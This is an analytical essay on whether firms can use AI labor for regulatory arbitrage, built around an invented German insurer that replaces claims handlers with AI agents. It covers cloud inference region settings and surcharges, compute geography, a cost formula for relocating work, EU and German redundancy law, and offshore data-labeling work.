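# Regulatory arbitrage when AI labor can be relocated to any jurisdiction

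## What regulatory arbitrage with AI labor means

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it while its economic substance stays the same. Shipowners do this by registering vessels in countries with mild crew rules, and multinational companies by booking profits in countries that tax them lightly. AI labor, meaning work done by AI systems that people used to be paid for or would otherwise be paid for, may offer a new way to do it. German employment law protects a claims handler in Cologne because she works there. If software takes over her files, the computers it runs on may be in any country, so her employer might pick the country whose labor, tax or liability law suits it best.

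### One insurer, four places

In an invented example, a German insurer replaces 200 claims handlers, whose payroll is 12 million euros a year, with AI agents that it buys from a US developer for 2 million euros a year. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. Here, an agent reads the claim, looks up the policy, checks the repair bill and prepares the payment. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes delegating tasks to other agents, so one claim may pass through several systems, which may run in different countries.

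The agents need compute, the chips and data centers on which developers train and run AI models. The insurer pays for inference, which is running a finished model to produce output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as applying what the model learned in training. Developers commonly charge by the token, a small unit of text used to measure a model's input and output. Someone also has to host the model, which means keeping it on owned or rented machines and making it available from there. The insurer's own office needs little more than an internet connection.

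German insurers are already doing something close to this. Claims Journal's *Munich Re Unit to Cut 1,000 Positions as AI Takes Over Jobs* (2026) reports that Ergo, a unit of the reinsurer Munich Re, will cut about 1,000 telephony and claims processing positions in Germany by the end of 2030, partly because of AI and without forced redundancies. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reports that Allianz Partners, the travel and assistance arm of Allianz, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions across Europe after six months of talks with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. Allianz is also building AI agents for motor and health claims with the US developer Anthropic.

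Suppose an insurer runs its AI agents in Frankfurt and would rather run them in Virginia or Mumbai. At the large providers, the region is a service setting. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, reports that Amazon and Google let customers select regions, and that Anthropic's interface has a parameter that currently takes the value "us" or "global". The providers sell these controls to customers who want to keep inference inside a territory, but customers can also use them to move it out. After the switch, the agents still settle the same claims for the same policyholders.

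The developer's jurisdiction can also change. The US developer could sign the contract through a subsidiary in Ireland or Singapore. Or the insurer could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so that no foreign supplier is involved.

The human supervisors take more effort to move. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system in which seven agents handle tasks from coverage checks to fraud detection and a human makes the final payout decision. If the invented insurer needs ten such people (also an invented figure), it could hire them in Manila instead of Cologne. It would have to recruit, train and dismiss people, but moving ten jobs is much easier than moving 200, so automation makes the remaining human work easier to move too.

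Customers do not move when a company relocates its AI labor. If a policyholder's kitchen floods in Leipzig, the insurer is still dealing with a customer in Germany, and it can change that only by giving up its German business.

In the example, the insurer saves 10 million euros a year (an invented figure, like the others) as soon as it replaces its staff, even if every server and supervisor stays in Germany. It no longer pays social contributions on 200 salaries because it no longer pays those salaries, regardless of where the work is done. Only savings beyond these can be attributed to relocation.

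### Arbitrage and its neighbors

*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) collects the standard legal definitions of regulatory arbitrage. Frank Partnoy, writing about financial derivatives in 1997, defined it as transactions "designed specifically to reduce costs or capture profit opportunities" that differences in law create. Victor Fleischer, a tax scholar, describes it as exploiting "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". The most useful test comes from Annelise Riles, who writes that in regulatory arbitrage "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice".

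Pollman also distinguishes two types of regulatory arbitrage. Jurisdictional arbitrage uses differences between the laws of two or more places. Categorical arbitrage uses differences in how the law treats similar activities, often within one country, as when Uber classifies its drivers as something other than employees. Hosting the insurer's agents abroad would be jurisdictional. Replacing employees with a purchased service looks a little like categorical arbitrage, but the substance has changed too, since a machine now does the work.

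In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy a good where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the prices meet. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage does not close the price gap this way. In his example, a bank holds a share worth $100, and if capital rules add a cost of 1 percent, the share costs the bank $101. A derivative, here a contract that gives the bank the same economic position, might carry a charge of only 0.5 percent and so cost $100.50. Trading cannot remove the 50-cent difference, which lasts until lawmakers change the rule. Any legal advantage the insurer found abroad would last in the same way.

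Compliance is the easiest related practice to distinguish from arbitrage, at least in theory. A firm complies by changing what it does to satisfy a rule, whereas arbitrage changes which rule applies. In practice, the distinction can be hard to draw. Ahead of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Facebook rewrote its terms to move responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its US headquarters. Pollman treats this as arbitrage rather than as a company working out whom the new law covers. Her reading seems better because Facebook had managed those users from Ireland to benefit from low corporate tax, and moved them when managing them there began to bring added privacy obligations.

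Tax avoidance means lowering a tax bill lawfully. It isn't always arbitrage, since a firm that claims a research credit is doing what the legislature wanted, and much arbitrage concerns labor, privacy or liability rather than tax. Apple's tax arrangement was both. The company placed billions in profit in subsidiaries that exploited differences between US and Irish law, and when Irish officials cracked down, it moved the arrangement to Jersey. This would be ordinary tax planning if Ireland had simply meant to offer a low rate, but the crackdown suggests that was not its intent.

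The legal scholar Leo Katz named the zone between illegal evasion and lawful avoidance "avoision". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) places conduct in this zone if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and is profitable. The paper's hard case concerns the EU AI Act. A firm runs all its models outside the EU and sends the output to people who are also outside it. Those people make the decisions, and only the decisions reach users in the EU. The firm can then argue that nobody in the EU is using the output of an AI system. The act's preamble extends its reach to foreign providers to prevent circumvention, but Yew and colleagues think the human decision-makers still leave room for the argument. The invented insurer would gain nothing from this, because the act also covers users of AI systems who are established in the EU. A foreign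 contractor handling its claims might try the argument. Its strength would depend largely on whether the contractor's staff read the files or approve the AI's output without reading them, which is hard to check from Germany. Partnoy wants scholars to stop calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" and to ask whether the parties reasonably believed that they deserved the lighter treatment.

Ordinary offshoring is not arbitrage by Riles's test, because a firm that moves work to find lower wages or scarce skills is responding to differences that are not legal. Amazon's delivery drones are harder to classify. When US aviation rules were restrictive and test permits slow, the company moved drone research to the Canadian border and to Britain. It moved because of the law, but it moved real research, much as in any relocation. The insurer's supervisors are hard to classify for a different reason.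 Manila differs from Cologne in both wages and employment law, and no one outside the firm can say which difference determined its choice.

States engage in regulatory competition and firms engage in regulatory arbitrage, and each encourages the other. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models the interaction as a three-step game in which a government regulates, companies adapt or engage in arbitrage, and the government then either tolerates the arbitrage or extends its rules across borders. India's recent offer to data centers fits both descriptions. Bloomberg Government's *India Data Center Safe Harbor Shows US States Must Stop Handouts* (2026) describes a 20-year tax holiday for global data centers, along with a 15 percent safe harbor for the prices that companies in one group charge each other for data services, which spares them audits and litigation. A firm that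 accepts the offer is using India's law as India intends, but from the point of view of the country it leaves, it may still be avoiding a rule.

### Connecting factors

A firm can engage in jurisdictional arbitrage only if it can change the fact that ties it to a country's law, which lawyers call a connecting factor. For example, a person's habitual residence can decide which country's law governs maintenance payments (Siehr 2012, *Connecting Factors (PIL)*). Five connecting factors matter most for AI labor, and the cost of changing them varies greatly.

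| Connecting factor | In the insurer example (invented) | How cheaply the firm can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Server: where the model runs | A data center in Frankfurt | Very cheaply, by a service setting, unless data rules or a contract fix the region |
| Company: where the supplier or user has its seat | Developer in the US, insurer in Germany | Cheaply for the developer, through a subsidiary; expensively for the insurer, with its license and managers in Germany |
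| Worker: where people do the work | Ten supervisors in Cologne | At moderate cost, since few people remain; the agents' share of the work has no worker |
| Customer: where the buyer or user is | Policyholders in Germany | Only by giving up the business |
| Harm: where the damage occurs | Wherever a policyholder goes without money after a wrong refusal | Hardly at all, since it mostly follows the customer |

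Firms prefer the factors near the top of the table, but courts may disagree. When Google faced claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that its conduct had taken place on remote servers and so lay outside the state's reach. Yew and colleagues report that the court refused to dismiss the case, citing the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. This was an early ruling in one case, but the court gave more weight to where the photographs were taken and uploaded, which Google could not control, than to where the servers were, the factor Google could most easily control.

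### The worry as an argument

The fear about AI labor, spelled out, runs like this:

1. Firms can move AI work from one country to another cheaply.
2. Legal duties attach to the place where the work is done.
3. So a firm that moves the work sheds the duties.
4. Firms will therefore move it.
5. States will then cut their rules or lose control.

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* asks whether AI will do for cognitive labor what the shipping container did for manufacturing, which was to make it cheap to produce goods far from their buyers. The essay argues that wherever firms can easily choose their jurisdiction, as with company charters in the United States, states race to the bottom to attract them. Headquarters, managers, shareholders and the need to do business in major markets tie firms to a place, but these ties weaken as agents produce a growing share of output and "a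 greater fraction of 'labour' can hop between datacentres". In science, for example, once AI systems design experiments as well as the best researchers do, progress would depend less on the talent gathered at elite universities, although equipment and practical know-how would keep much research where it is for now. The essay predicts that Europe will struggle to attract the new growth because firms will go where inference compute is plentiful, rules are friendly and electricity is cheap.

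Only one of those three attractions is law, so a firm that moves its agents to be near cheap power is doing ordinary offshoring, not regulatory arbitrage. In the container comparison, factories that moved abroad left their home country's labor law behind, but their goods still had to meet the product rules of the country where people bought them. The essay makes a fair case that AI work will move more easily, but it hardly discusses which duties a firm would leave behind by moving it.

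Data rules limit how easily AI labor can move. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) treats inference as a load that can follow cheap power around the world, but its model also accounts for finance and health care data rules that reduce the number of places where inference can run. A health insurer's claims contain a lot of this regulated data. The next section, on how easily AI work can be moved between countries, and the later section on data localization test premise 1.

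Premise 2 looks like the weakest part of the argument to a lawyer, because it relies on only one of the five connecting factors. Step 3 follows only if duties attach solely to the place where the work is done, and that place is the server's location. The sections on employment law, on taxing the profit from an agent's work and on liability for harm from abroad each discuss whether this holds in one body of law. The section on rules that apply wherever the customer is covers the clearest counterexample.

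Even if some duties do fall away, firms may still not move. Pollman's essay mainly asks why there isn't more arbitrage, given how much laws differ around the world. Fleischer had listed transaction costs and legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, and Pollman adds others. One is social license, the public's tolerance of a business. Uber lost its London license in 2017 after a run of scandals, including its use of software to evade enforcement officers, and won it back only after accepting new oversight. Another is bundling, which means that a place's laws and resources come together, so a firm cannot take only the rule it likes. Amazon could have put its second headquarters almost anywhere but chose the expensive Washington and New York areas, though it soon dropped New York after a public outcry.

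Both constraints look weaker for AI labor than for most things. Social license works only if the public sees what is happening, and an insurer that moves its AI work abroad by changing a region setting is unlikely to draw protests. Bundling is weaker too, since a firm can rent compute in a country without taking on its schools, courts or housing costs. The pull of the market remains strong. After litigation in the Netherlands, the file-sharing service Kazaa passed to a company in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with no copyright law, but legitimate services such as iTunes eventually overtook it. The offshoring evidence and the section on tax havens and real activity (the staff, assets and decisions a firm actually has in a country) test premise 4.

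Policy arguments tend to start from the last step. Tshilidzi Marwala (2026), in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax, and warns of a race to the bottom. OpenAI has argued against regulation by warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that this refuge is partly imaginary, because China, the rival usually named, has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments before release. Both sides are talking about where companies *develop* models. A rule on development can apply in one country while the finished model is used to settle claims in another, so even good evidence on that dispute would tell us little about the insurer.

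Premise 5 also omits a third option besides cutting rules and losing control, which is to tie the rule to something the firm cannot move. The customer is the obvious candidate, since the German policyholder in Leipzig is the only part of the example that the firm cannot relocate by changing a setting. The sections on replacing payroll tax, competition between states for AI business, and jurisdiction based on compute location cover how states respond to the pressure.

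## How easily AI work can be moved between countries

The insurer can move its AI agents from Frankfurt to Mumbai without laying off anyone in Germany or hiring anyone in India. A trained model is a set of files holding weights, the numerical values that training produced. A provider can keep identical copies of these files in several countries, and the output hardly depends on which copy handles a request. To move the work, someone changes the address to which the insurer's software sends its requests. Each claim then goes to India as text and perhaps a few photographs, and the result comes back the same way.

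Between model queries, an agent also runs code, opens stored documents and looks things up in the insurer's own systems, and each of these steps may happen in a different country. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers can choose where inference runs with every request, but they choose only once, when they set up a workspace, where Anthropic stores data and executes code. The United States is currently the only choice for storage and code execution. Connected services such as Slack run on their own infrastructure, which Anthropic warns may be outside the US even if the customer restricts inference to the US. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* also separates storage from inference. An insurer that has "moved its agents to India" might therefore run its model queries in India and its code in the US, and keep its policy records in Cologne. Under a law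 that applies where the work is done, any of these three countries could count, as could the country where the agents' supervisors work.

### Who picks the country

If the insurer buys its agents directly from the developer, the developer mostly decides where they run. Anthropic's own service has two settings, "us" and "global", and neither guarantees that the work stays in Germany. Under "global", the default, each request may run in any country with available capacity.

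A cloud company that hosts the developer's model gives the customer more say over where requests are processed. Amazon's customers can keep requests in a single region, keep them within a wider area such as the EU, or let them go anywhere, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*. Microsoft offers the same three levels, with up to 27 single regions, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*. Google has added EU-wide and US-wide options for Anthropic's Claude models. These options pool the capacity of several regions and route each request among them, as Google engineer Tao Li explains. With an area-wide setting, the provider chooses the country within the area. If Germany alone taxed inference, a provider could serve a customer with an EU setting from another EU country without the customer doing anything.

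With a hosted model, the provider is better placed than the employer to move the work, and there are few large providers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. They also run much of it outside their home country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operate 18 percent of them, or 48 percent by investment value. These figures are rough, because the data end in 2024 and more than half the projects have no identified operator. Still, the insurer could well move its agents from Frankfurt to Mumbai and find the same American company running the machines.

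### Models that anyone can download

The insurer decides alone only if it runs an open-weight model on machines that it owns or rents. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, and found that the models are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the German company Siemens is also experimenting with Chinese AI.

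Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, the food delivery company, has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Airbnb could run the same model files in any other country with suitable chips without telling Alibaba.

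Such use is hard to see from outside. A company can download a model without dealing with its developer, and the committees concluded that spending figures are a poor guide to how many firms do so. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading repository. This is a crude measure, since a download count doesn't show who used a model or for what. Even buyers may not know what a product is built on. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this came out only when an independent developer identified it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists, among other remedies, an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains.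 That would help a government that cares about where models come from, but it wouldn't show a tax office where they run.

Companies can also come to depend on a particular open-weight model. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost at once. Moving the same model to another country should be quicker than replacing it, because the files and the software written around them stay the same. The committees also note that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier models before release and keep the most sensitive ones at home. Companies would keep the copies they already have, but those copies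 would become outdated.

A company that controls where its AI runs can't always move it cheaply. If the insurer buys its own machines and installs them in Cologne, it has sunk money into a building there, and a competitor using a hosted service can leave Germany faster. Renting chips instead restores most of the flexibility, but only in countries where someone rents them out.

### What it costs to stay in one place

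The large providers now publish what they charge for keeping inference in one place. The prices below are in US dollars per million tokens, with input listed first. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on August 31. The OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, with its 10 percent surcharge for regional processing added.

| Service and model | Routed anywhere | Kept in one country or area |
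|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 / 25.00 | 5.50 / 27.50 (US only) |
| Amazon's cloud, Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 / 25.00 | 5.50 / 27.50 |
| Amazon's GovCloud regions for US government and other sensitive work, Claude Opus 5 | not offered | 6.00 / 30.00 |
| Google's cloud, Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 / 25.00 | 5.50 / 27.50 |
| OpenAI's own service, GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 / 40.00 | 8.80 / 44.00 |

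Customers who want their AI work to stay in one place pay a surcharge, which is 10 percent nearly everywhere. A firm that lets its work run wherever there is capacity therefore pays less than one that insists on a particular location, such as Frankfurt.

Anthropic also lists a single regional price for each model on Amazon's and Google's clouds, not a price per country. At list price, a customer that moves its work from Frankfurt to Mumbai pays the same, provided both regions offer the model. Cheap electricity in one country may well affect where a provider builds, but it doesn't make that country's region cheaper for the customer. This matters for Riles's test because a customer choosing between two regions at the same price doesn't have the most obvious non-legal reason to prefer one of them.

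The surcharge also gives a rough idea of how much a firm values its location. Suppose the insurer spends its whole 2 million euros (invented, like all its figures) on tokens at the regional price. Allowing worldwide routing would cut the bill to about 1.82 million. If the insurer keeps paying for a European location, staying there must be worth at least 180,000 euros a year to it, whether because of data rules, promises to clients or its lawyers' caution.

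### Chips and electricity

AI work can move only to places with chips to run it. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at the University of Oxford, who counted the regions of nine cloud companies. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries. The EU had 27 of the regions with chips, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. A firm that relies on the big clouds can therefore choose from about 33 countries, which include few of the small islands often described as tax havens. The count left out smaller local providers, which would add some countries.

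AI data center capacity is far more concentrated than the number of regions suggests. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories AI-oriented data centers from public records. In 2024 the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts, or 67 percent. If companies build everything they have announced, it will have 35.3 of 48.5 gigawatts in 2030, or 73 percent, followed by China with 2.5 and the United Kingdom with 1.4. The ten largest countries would have 93 percent. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because public records there are thin. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China at around 15 percent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, compared with about 75 percent for the United States.

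Moving AI work abroad is easier for one firm than for many at once. The insurer needs a tiny fraction of one data center, which almost any of the 33 countries could supply. If a tenth of the planned American capacity had to go elsewhere, it would need 3.5 gigawatts, more than the inventory shows for all of China in 2030. Once the first firms had easily found room, later ones would have to wait for new data centers to be built.

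Construction is slow mainly because of electricity. Xie and colleagues report that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, while gas turbines can be installed in weeks. Developers in a hurry therefore generate power on site, and the inventory suggests that on-site plants will supply 20 percent of the electricity for American AI data centers by 2030. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that compute is not interchangeable between places because power, cooling and reliability differ. But these limits change with investment. According to the Carnegie Endowment, grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints in the United States, while Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Xie and colleagues project that the electricity used by AI data centers will grow about eightfold in Malaysia and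 nearly tenfold in India between 2024 and 2030.

Export controls limit supply more directly. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which has led some Chinese developers to train their models abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The controls matter little to a German insurer, except that they determine which countries can offer it up-to-date chips.

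### Training and inference

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a developer must keep them close together and supply them with a great deal of power for weeks or months. In the Oxford census, only 24 of the 33 countries had hardware suited to training, and the other nine could run finished models but not train them. The size of a site also matters, and the four largest campuses in Xie and colleagues' inventory account for 10.1 gigawatts of the load expected in 2030, about a fifth of the world total.

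Inference is easy to divide among countries because each insurance claim is a separate job. One provider can handle a claim in Finland and another can handle the next in Spain, so a small country with one modest data center can compete for the work. Training is hard to move while it is under way, but it produces a set of files that can be moved anywhere afterwards. Relocating AI labor therefore means relocating inference, and rules on training affect the insurer's agents only if a country attaches conditions to the model that still apply when it is used.

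### Delay, data and people

Distance delays the insurer's work very little. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between Frankfurt and Mumbai takes at least 65 milliseconds. An agent that queries the model 50 times for one claim (an invented figure) would lose some three seconds, or perhaps six or seven on real cable routes. A customer waiting for a kitchen repair will not notice. Providers' prices suggest that a lot of work can wait much longer. Anthropic halves its price for batch jobs, and OpenAI takes 30 percent off background requests that may take two hours and 40 percent off those that may take eight. Letting the work run anywhere saves only about 9 percent of the regional price. Callers do notice pauses, however, and Li recommends Google's single regions where low delay matters. Of the jobs Ergo is cutting, phone work would be harder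 to serve from Mumbai than claims processing.

Customer data is a stronger constraint on where the work can be done. Data-localization laws can bar certain records from leaving the country, and where they don't, a firm may still want the model close to the records for security. The House committees found that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, which helps explain how Airbnb can use them. Buyers with strict security needs pay extra, as the GovCloud prices show. A firm that hosts its own model also has to guard the machines itself, which is harder in a country where it has no staff.

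Contracts can restrict moving AI work between countries more than the technology does. On Anthropic's service, an administrator can limit inference to approved locations, and requests that name any other location then fail. Changing that setting takes a minute, but a company that chose it because it had promised a client or a regulator to keep data in one place has to renegotiate the promise first.

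The physical part of the job is tied to Leipzig because people and equipment have to be there to inspect the flooded kitchen and dry it out. Even this tie may weaken. Inference Magazine quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that an AI system could coach an untrained worker through a headset, so a place would need willing workers more than local expertise. The insurer's inspections would then be cheaper, but they would still happen in Leipzig. The ten supervisors don't tie the agents to a location, because they can approve payouts in Cologne whether the model runs in Frankfurt or Mumbai.

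### When a move pays

All of this fits into one comparison. A firm moves its AI work when

S > C + F / N

where S is the yearly saving on charges tied to the server's place, C is the added yearly cost of running the work elsewhere, F is the one-off cost of moving, and N is the number of years over which the firm expects to benefit. S counts only charges that really depend on where the server is. If a tax follows the policyholder instead, S is zero and the firm gains nothing by moving.

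Suppose Germany puts a 20 percent levy on AI services that run on German servers, and the insurer's supplier passes all of it on to the insurer. On 2 million euros, S is 400,000 euros a year. The insurer can avoid the levy in two ways. The moving costs below are invented.

| | Another EU country | A country outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving, S | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Added running cost, C | 0 | 180,000 |
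| One-off cost, F | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| F spread over three years | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Yearly result of moving | 300,000 gained | 80,000 lost |
| Levy at which moving breaks even | 5 percent | 24 percent |

C is zero inside the EU because the regional list price is the same. Outside the EU, the insurer loses the benefits that made a European location worth 180,000 euros a year, and it pays more for legal review and for retesting the agents. On these figures, the insurer would move the work from Germany to a neighboring country rather than to Mumbai. The exact amounts may differ for other European firms with sensitive data, but for most of them the cheapest way to avoid a national levy should still be to move work to the nearest country under the same data law. A national levy would therefore push work to neighboring countries first.

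N is the hardest number to estimate. If the insurer expects parliament to extend the levy to agents run abroad after a year, N falls to one and the insurer has to recover the full 300,000 euro cost of moving in that year. Moving within the EU would still save it 100,000 euros. But the levy takes only 4 percent of the 10 million euros that the insurer saved by replacing its staff, so the company might never bother to move.

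A provider makes the same calculation with different numbers. It already keeps copies of the model in several countries, so F is close to zero, and C is small while it has idle chips elsewhere. Even a levy of 1 or 2 percent could lead it to send some requests abroad until those chips are busy. After that, it needs new data centers, and F becomes the price of a building, its chips and its power supply. Few companies would abandon a working data center over such a small levy, but they might well build the next one across the border.

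## Employment law and the evidence from offshoring

Employment law gives the insurer no reason to move its AI agents. Minimum wages, limits on working hours and protection against dismissal apply to people who work for an employer, and no country gives AI agents that status. In Frankfurt, the agents can already settle claims all night without overtime pay, and the insurer can switch them off without notice, so moving them to Mumbai would give it no more freedom. In the formula for when a move pays, employment law adds nothing to S, the yearly saving on charges tied to the server's location.

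Replacing workers with AI and choosing where to run the AI are separate decisions, and the worry that firms will use AI to escape labor law conflates them. When the insurer replaces 200 people with agents, it incurs a series of legal duties. Its later choice of where to run the agents doesn't change what it owes the people who have left.

### What the insurer owes the people it replaces

The claims handlers work in Cologne, so German and EU law determine what the insurer owes them. *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998) sets minimum rules for collective redundancies, meaning dismissals of many workers for reasons unrelated to them as individuals. Member states can choose between two sets of thresholds. The first is at least 30 dismissals within 30 days at a site with 300 or more workers, with lower numbers for smaller sites. The second is at least 20 dismissals within 90 days at a site of any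 size. An insurer that dismissed 200 handlers together would exceed all of these thresholds.

It would then have to consult the workers' representatives in good time, seeking agreement on ways to avoid dismissals or soften their effects. It would also have to tell them in writing the reasons for the dismissals, the number of people affected and the selection criteria. It would have to notify a public authority too, and the dismissals could take effect no sooner than 30 days after that. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2005, in a German case, that an employer may not give workers notice of dismissal until it has finished consulting and has notified the authority.

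German law goes further. Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001, available in English on the federal portal Gesetze im Internet), a works council in a company with more than 20 employees can negotiate with the employer over whether, when and how a major change will happen. The employer can go ahead if these talks fail. The two sides also negotiate a social plan to compensate the workers, and a conciliation committee can impose one if they can't agree.

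Suppose the handlers have worked for the insurer for ten years on average, and the social plan pays half a month's salary for each year of service. On a payroll of 12 million euros a year, the insurer would owe 5 million euros, half of the first year's saving, whether the AI agents ran in Frankfurt, Virginia or Mumbai. All the figures in this example are invented.

The insurer also couldn't avoid these duties by letting a parent company abroad make the decision. In *Bichat* (2018), three former employees of a passenger-handling company at a Berlin airport challenged their dismissals, and the European Court of Justice held that the duties apply even if another company with decisive influence over the employer makes the decision. Under the directive, an employer can't use its parent's failure to provide the necessary information as a defense.

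EU redundancy rules on land depend on where people work, though the EU could have tied them to something easier to move, as it did for ship crews. An employer dismissing seafarers notifies the state whose flag the ship flies, and shipowners can choose that flag, as the later section on competition between states for AI business explains.

Employers can still avoid much of the procedure, but not by moving a server. One way is to reduce staff gradually, as Ergo plans to, because leaving jobs unfilled when people retire or resign isn't dismissal.

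A company can also send the work to a contractor abroad first and automate it later. HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI. Hundreds of jobs disappeared without a formal layoff process at the bank. If the hypothetical insurer had moved its claims work to a contractor in Manila in 2015, it could now replace 200 people by ending a contract, without involving a German works council.

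Philippine law would give the contractor's employees some protection. The labor code entitles workers who lose their jobs to labor-saving devices to a month's pay, or to a month's pay for each year of service if that is more. This is twice the half-month in the German example, though on much lower wages. So the insurer would already have escaped German employment law in 2015, when it moved the human jobs.

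### Rules for the staff who remain

The insurer still employs ten supervisors, and software may well manage them. It could assign them claims to approve, time their decisions and rank them by speed. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. FGvW's *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights* describes how the Works Constitution Act came to cover AI after a parliamentary commission called for updated labor rights in 2020. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

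These rights belong to the workplace in Cologne, so hosting the monitoring software in Mumbai doesn't remove them. It might make them harder to use, because the council would have to find out what a system on a foreign server records. If the insurer hires its supervisors in Manila instead, the German rules don't cover those supervisors. In an invented example, ten supervisors on the handlers' average pay would cost 600,000 euros a year in Cologne and a quarter of that in Manila. The insurer would save 450,000 euros, more than it would save by escaping the 20 percent levy on German servers. Most of the saving would come from lower wages rather than lighter rules, so by Riles's test the move would be mostly ordinary offshoring.

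Professional licensing is harder to generalize about, because lawmakers have tied it to different places. American state medical boards generally treat care as happening where the patient is. A doctor in India who treats a patient in Ohio by video needs Ohio's permission, and moving to a country with looser licensing would not change that. Under the EU's 2011 directive on cross-border health care, telemedicine instead takes place where the provider is established. A provider in Estonia that treats a patient in Leipzig follows Estonian rules, so a company can choose its regulator by choosing where in the EU to establish itself. Germany's law on legal services applies to services provided entirely from abroad only if they concern German law.

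An AI agent holds no license, so these rules affect AI labor mainly through the licensed person who has to review or sign its work. If the license depends on where the patient is, a company can put the model and the reviewer in any country, but the reviewer must still meet the requirements of the patient's home state. If it depends on where the provider is, the company can look for a country with looser requirements for reviewers. German claims handlers don't need a personal license, so the insurer has little to gain from looser licensing rules abroad. An American insurer may have more to gain, since many states license the adjusters who assess claims.

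### The people behind the AI

Some of the human work in AI began in other countries rather than moving there from Germany or the United States. This work includes labeling training examples, rating model answers and removing violent material. Aguilar (2026), in *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, writes that Kenyan workers on Remotasks, a platform owned by the US company Scale AI, earn $1.50 to $2 an hour for work that may pay $15 or more in the United States. The platforms classify them as independent contractors, which excludes them from minimum wage rules, workplace safety standards and collective bargaining rights.

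Classifying labelers as contractors is categorical arbitrage, like Uber's, and would work in much the same way in Ohio. Hiring them in Kenya is partly jurisdictional arbitrage, but wages would be lower in Nairobi than in Ohio even if both places had the same labor code. Aguilar's essay overstates the role of law by attributing the whole wage gap to lax regulation.

Aguilar cites a 2025 survey by the labor rights group Equidem, which recorded 60 severe incidents of psychological harm, such as post-traumatic stress disorder and substance dependence, among 76 data workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. Some contracts lasted only five days, and moderators had 50 seconds to judge each item, which could show extreme violence or the sexual abuse of children. The sample is too small to show how common such harm is across the industry, but the short contracts alone would make it hard to claim sick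 pay or join a union.

A newer group of workers operates robots remotely. In Manila, they monitor shelf-stocking robots in Japanese convenience stores and take control when one gets stuck. They do physical work in Tokyo under Philippine employment law, which shop assistants could not do before. Similarly, if the insurer hired its supervisors in Manila, they would make decisions about flooded kitchens in Leipzig without any German labor rights.

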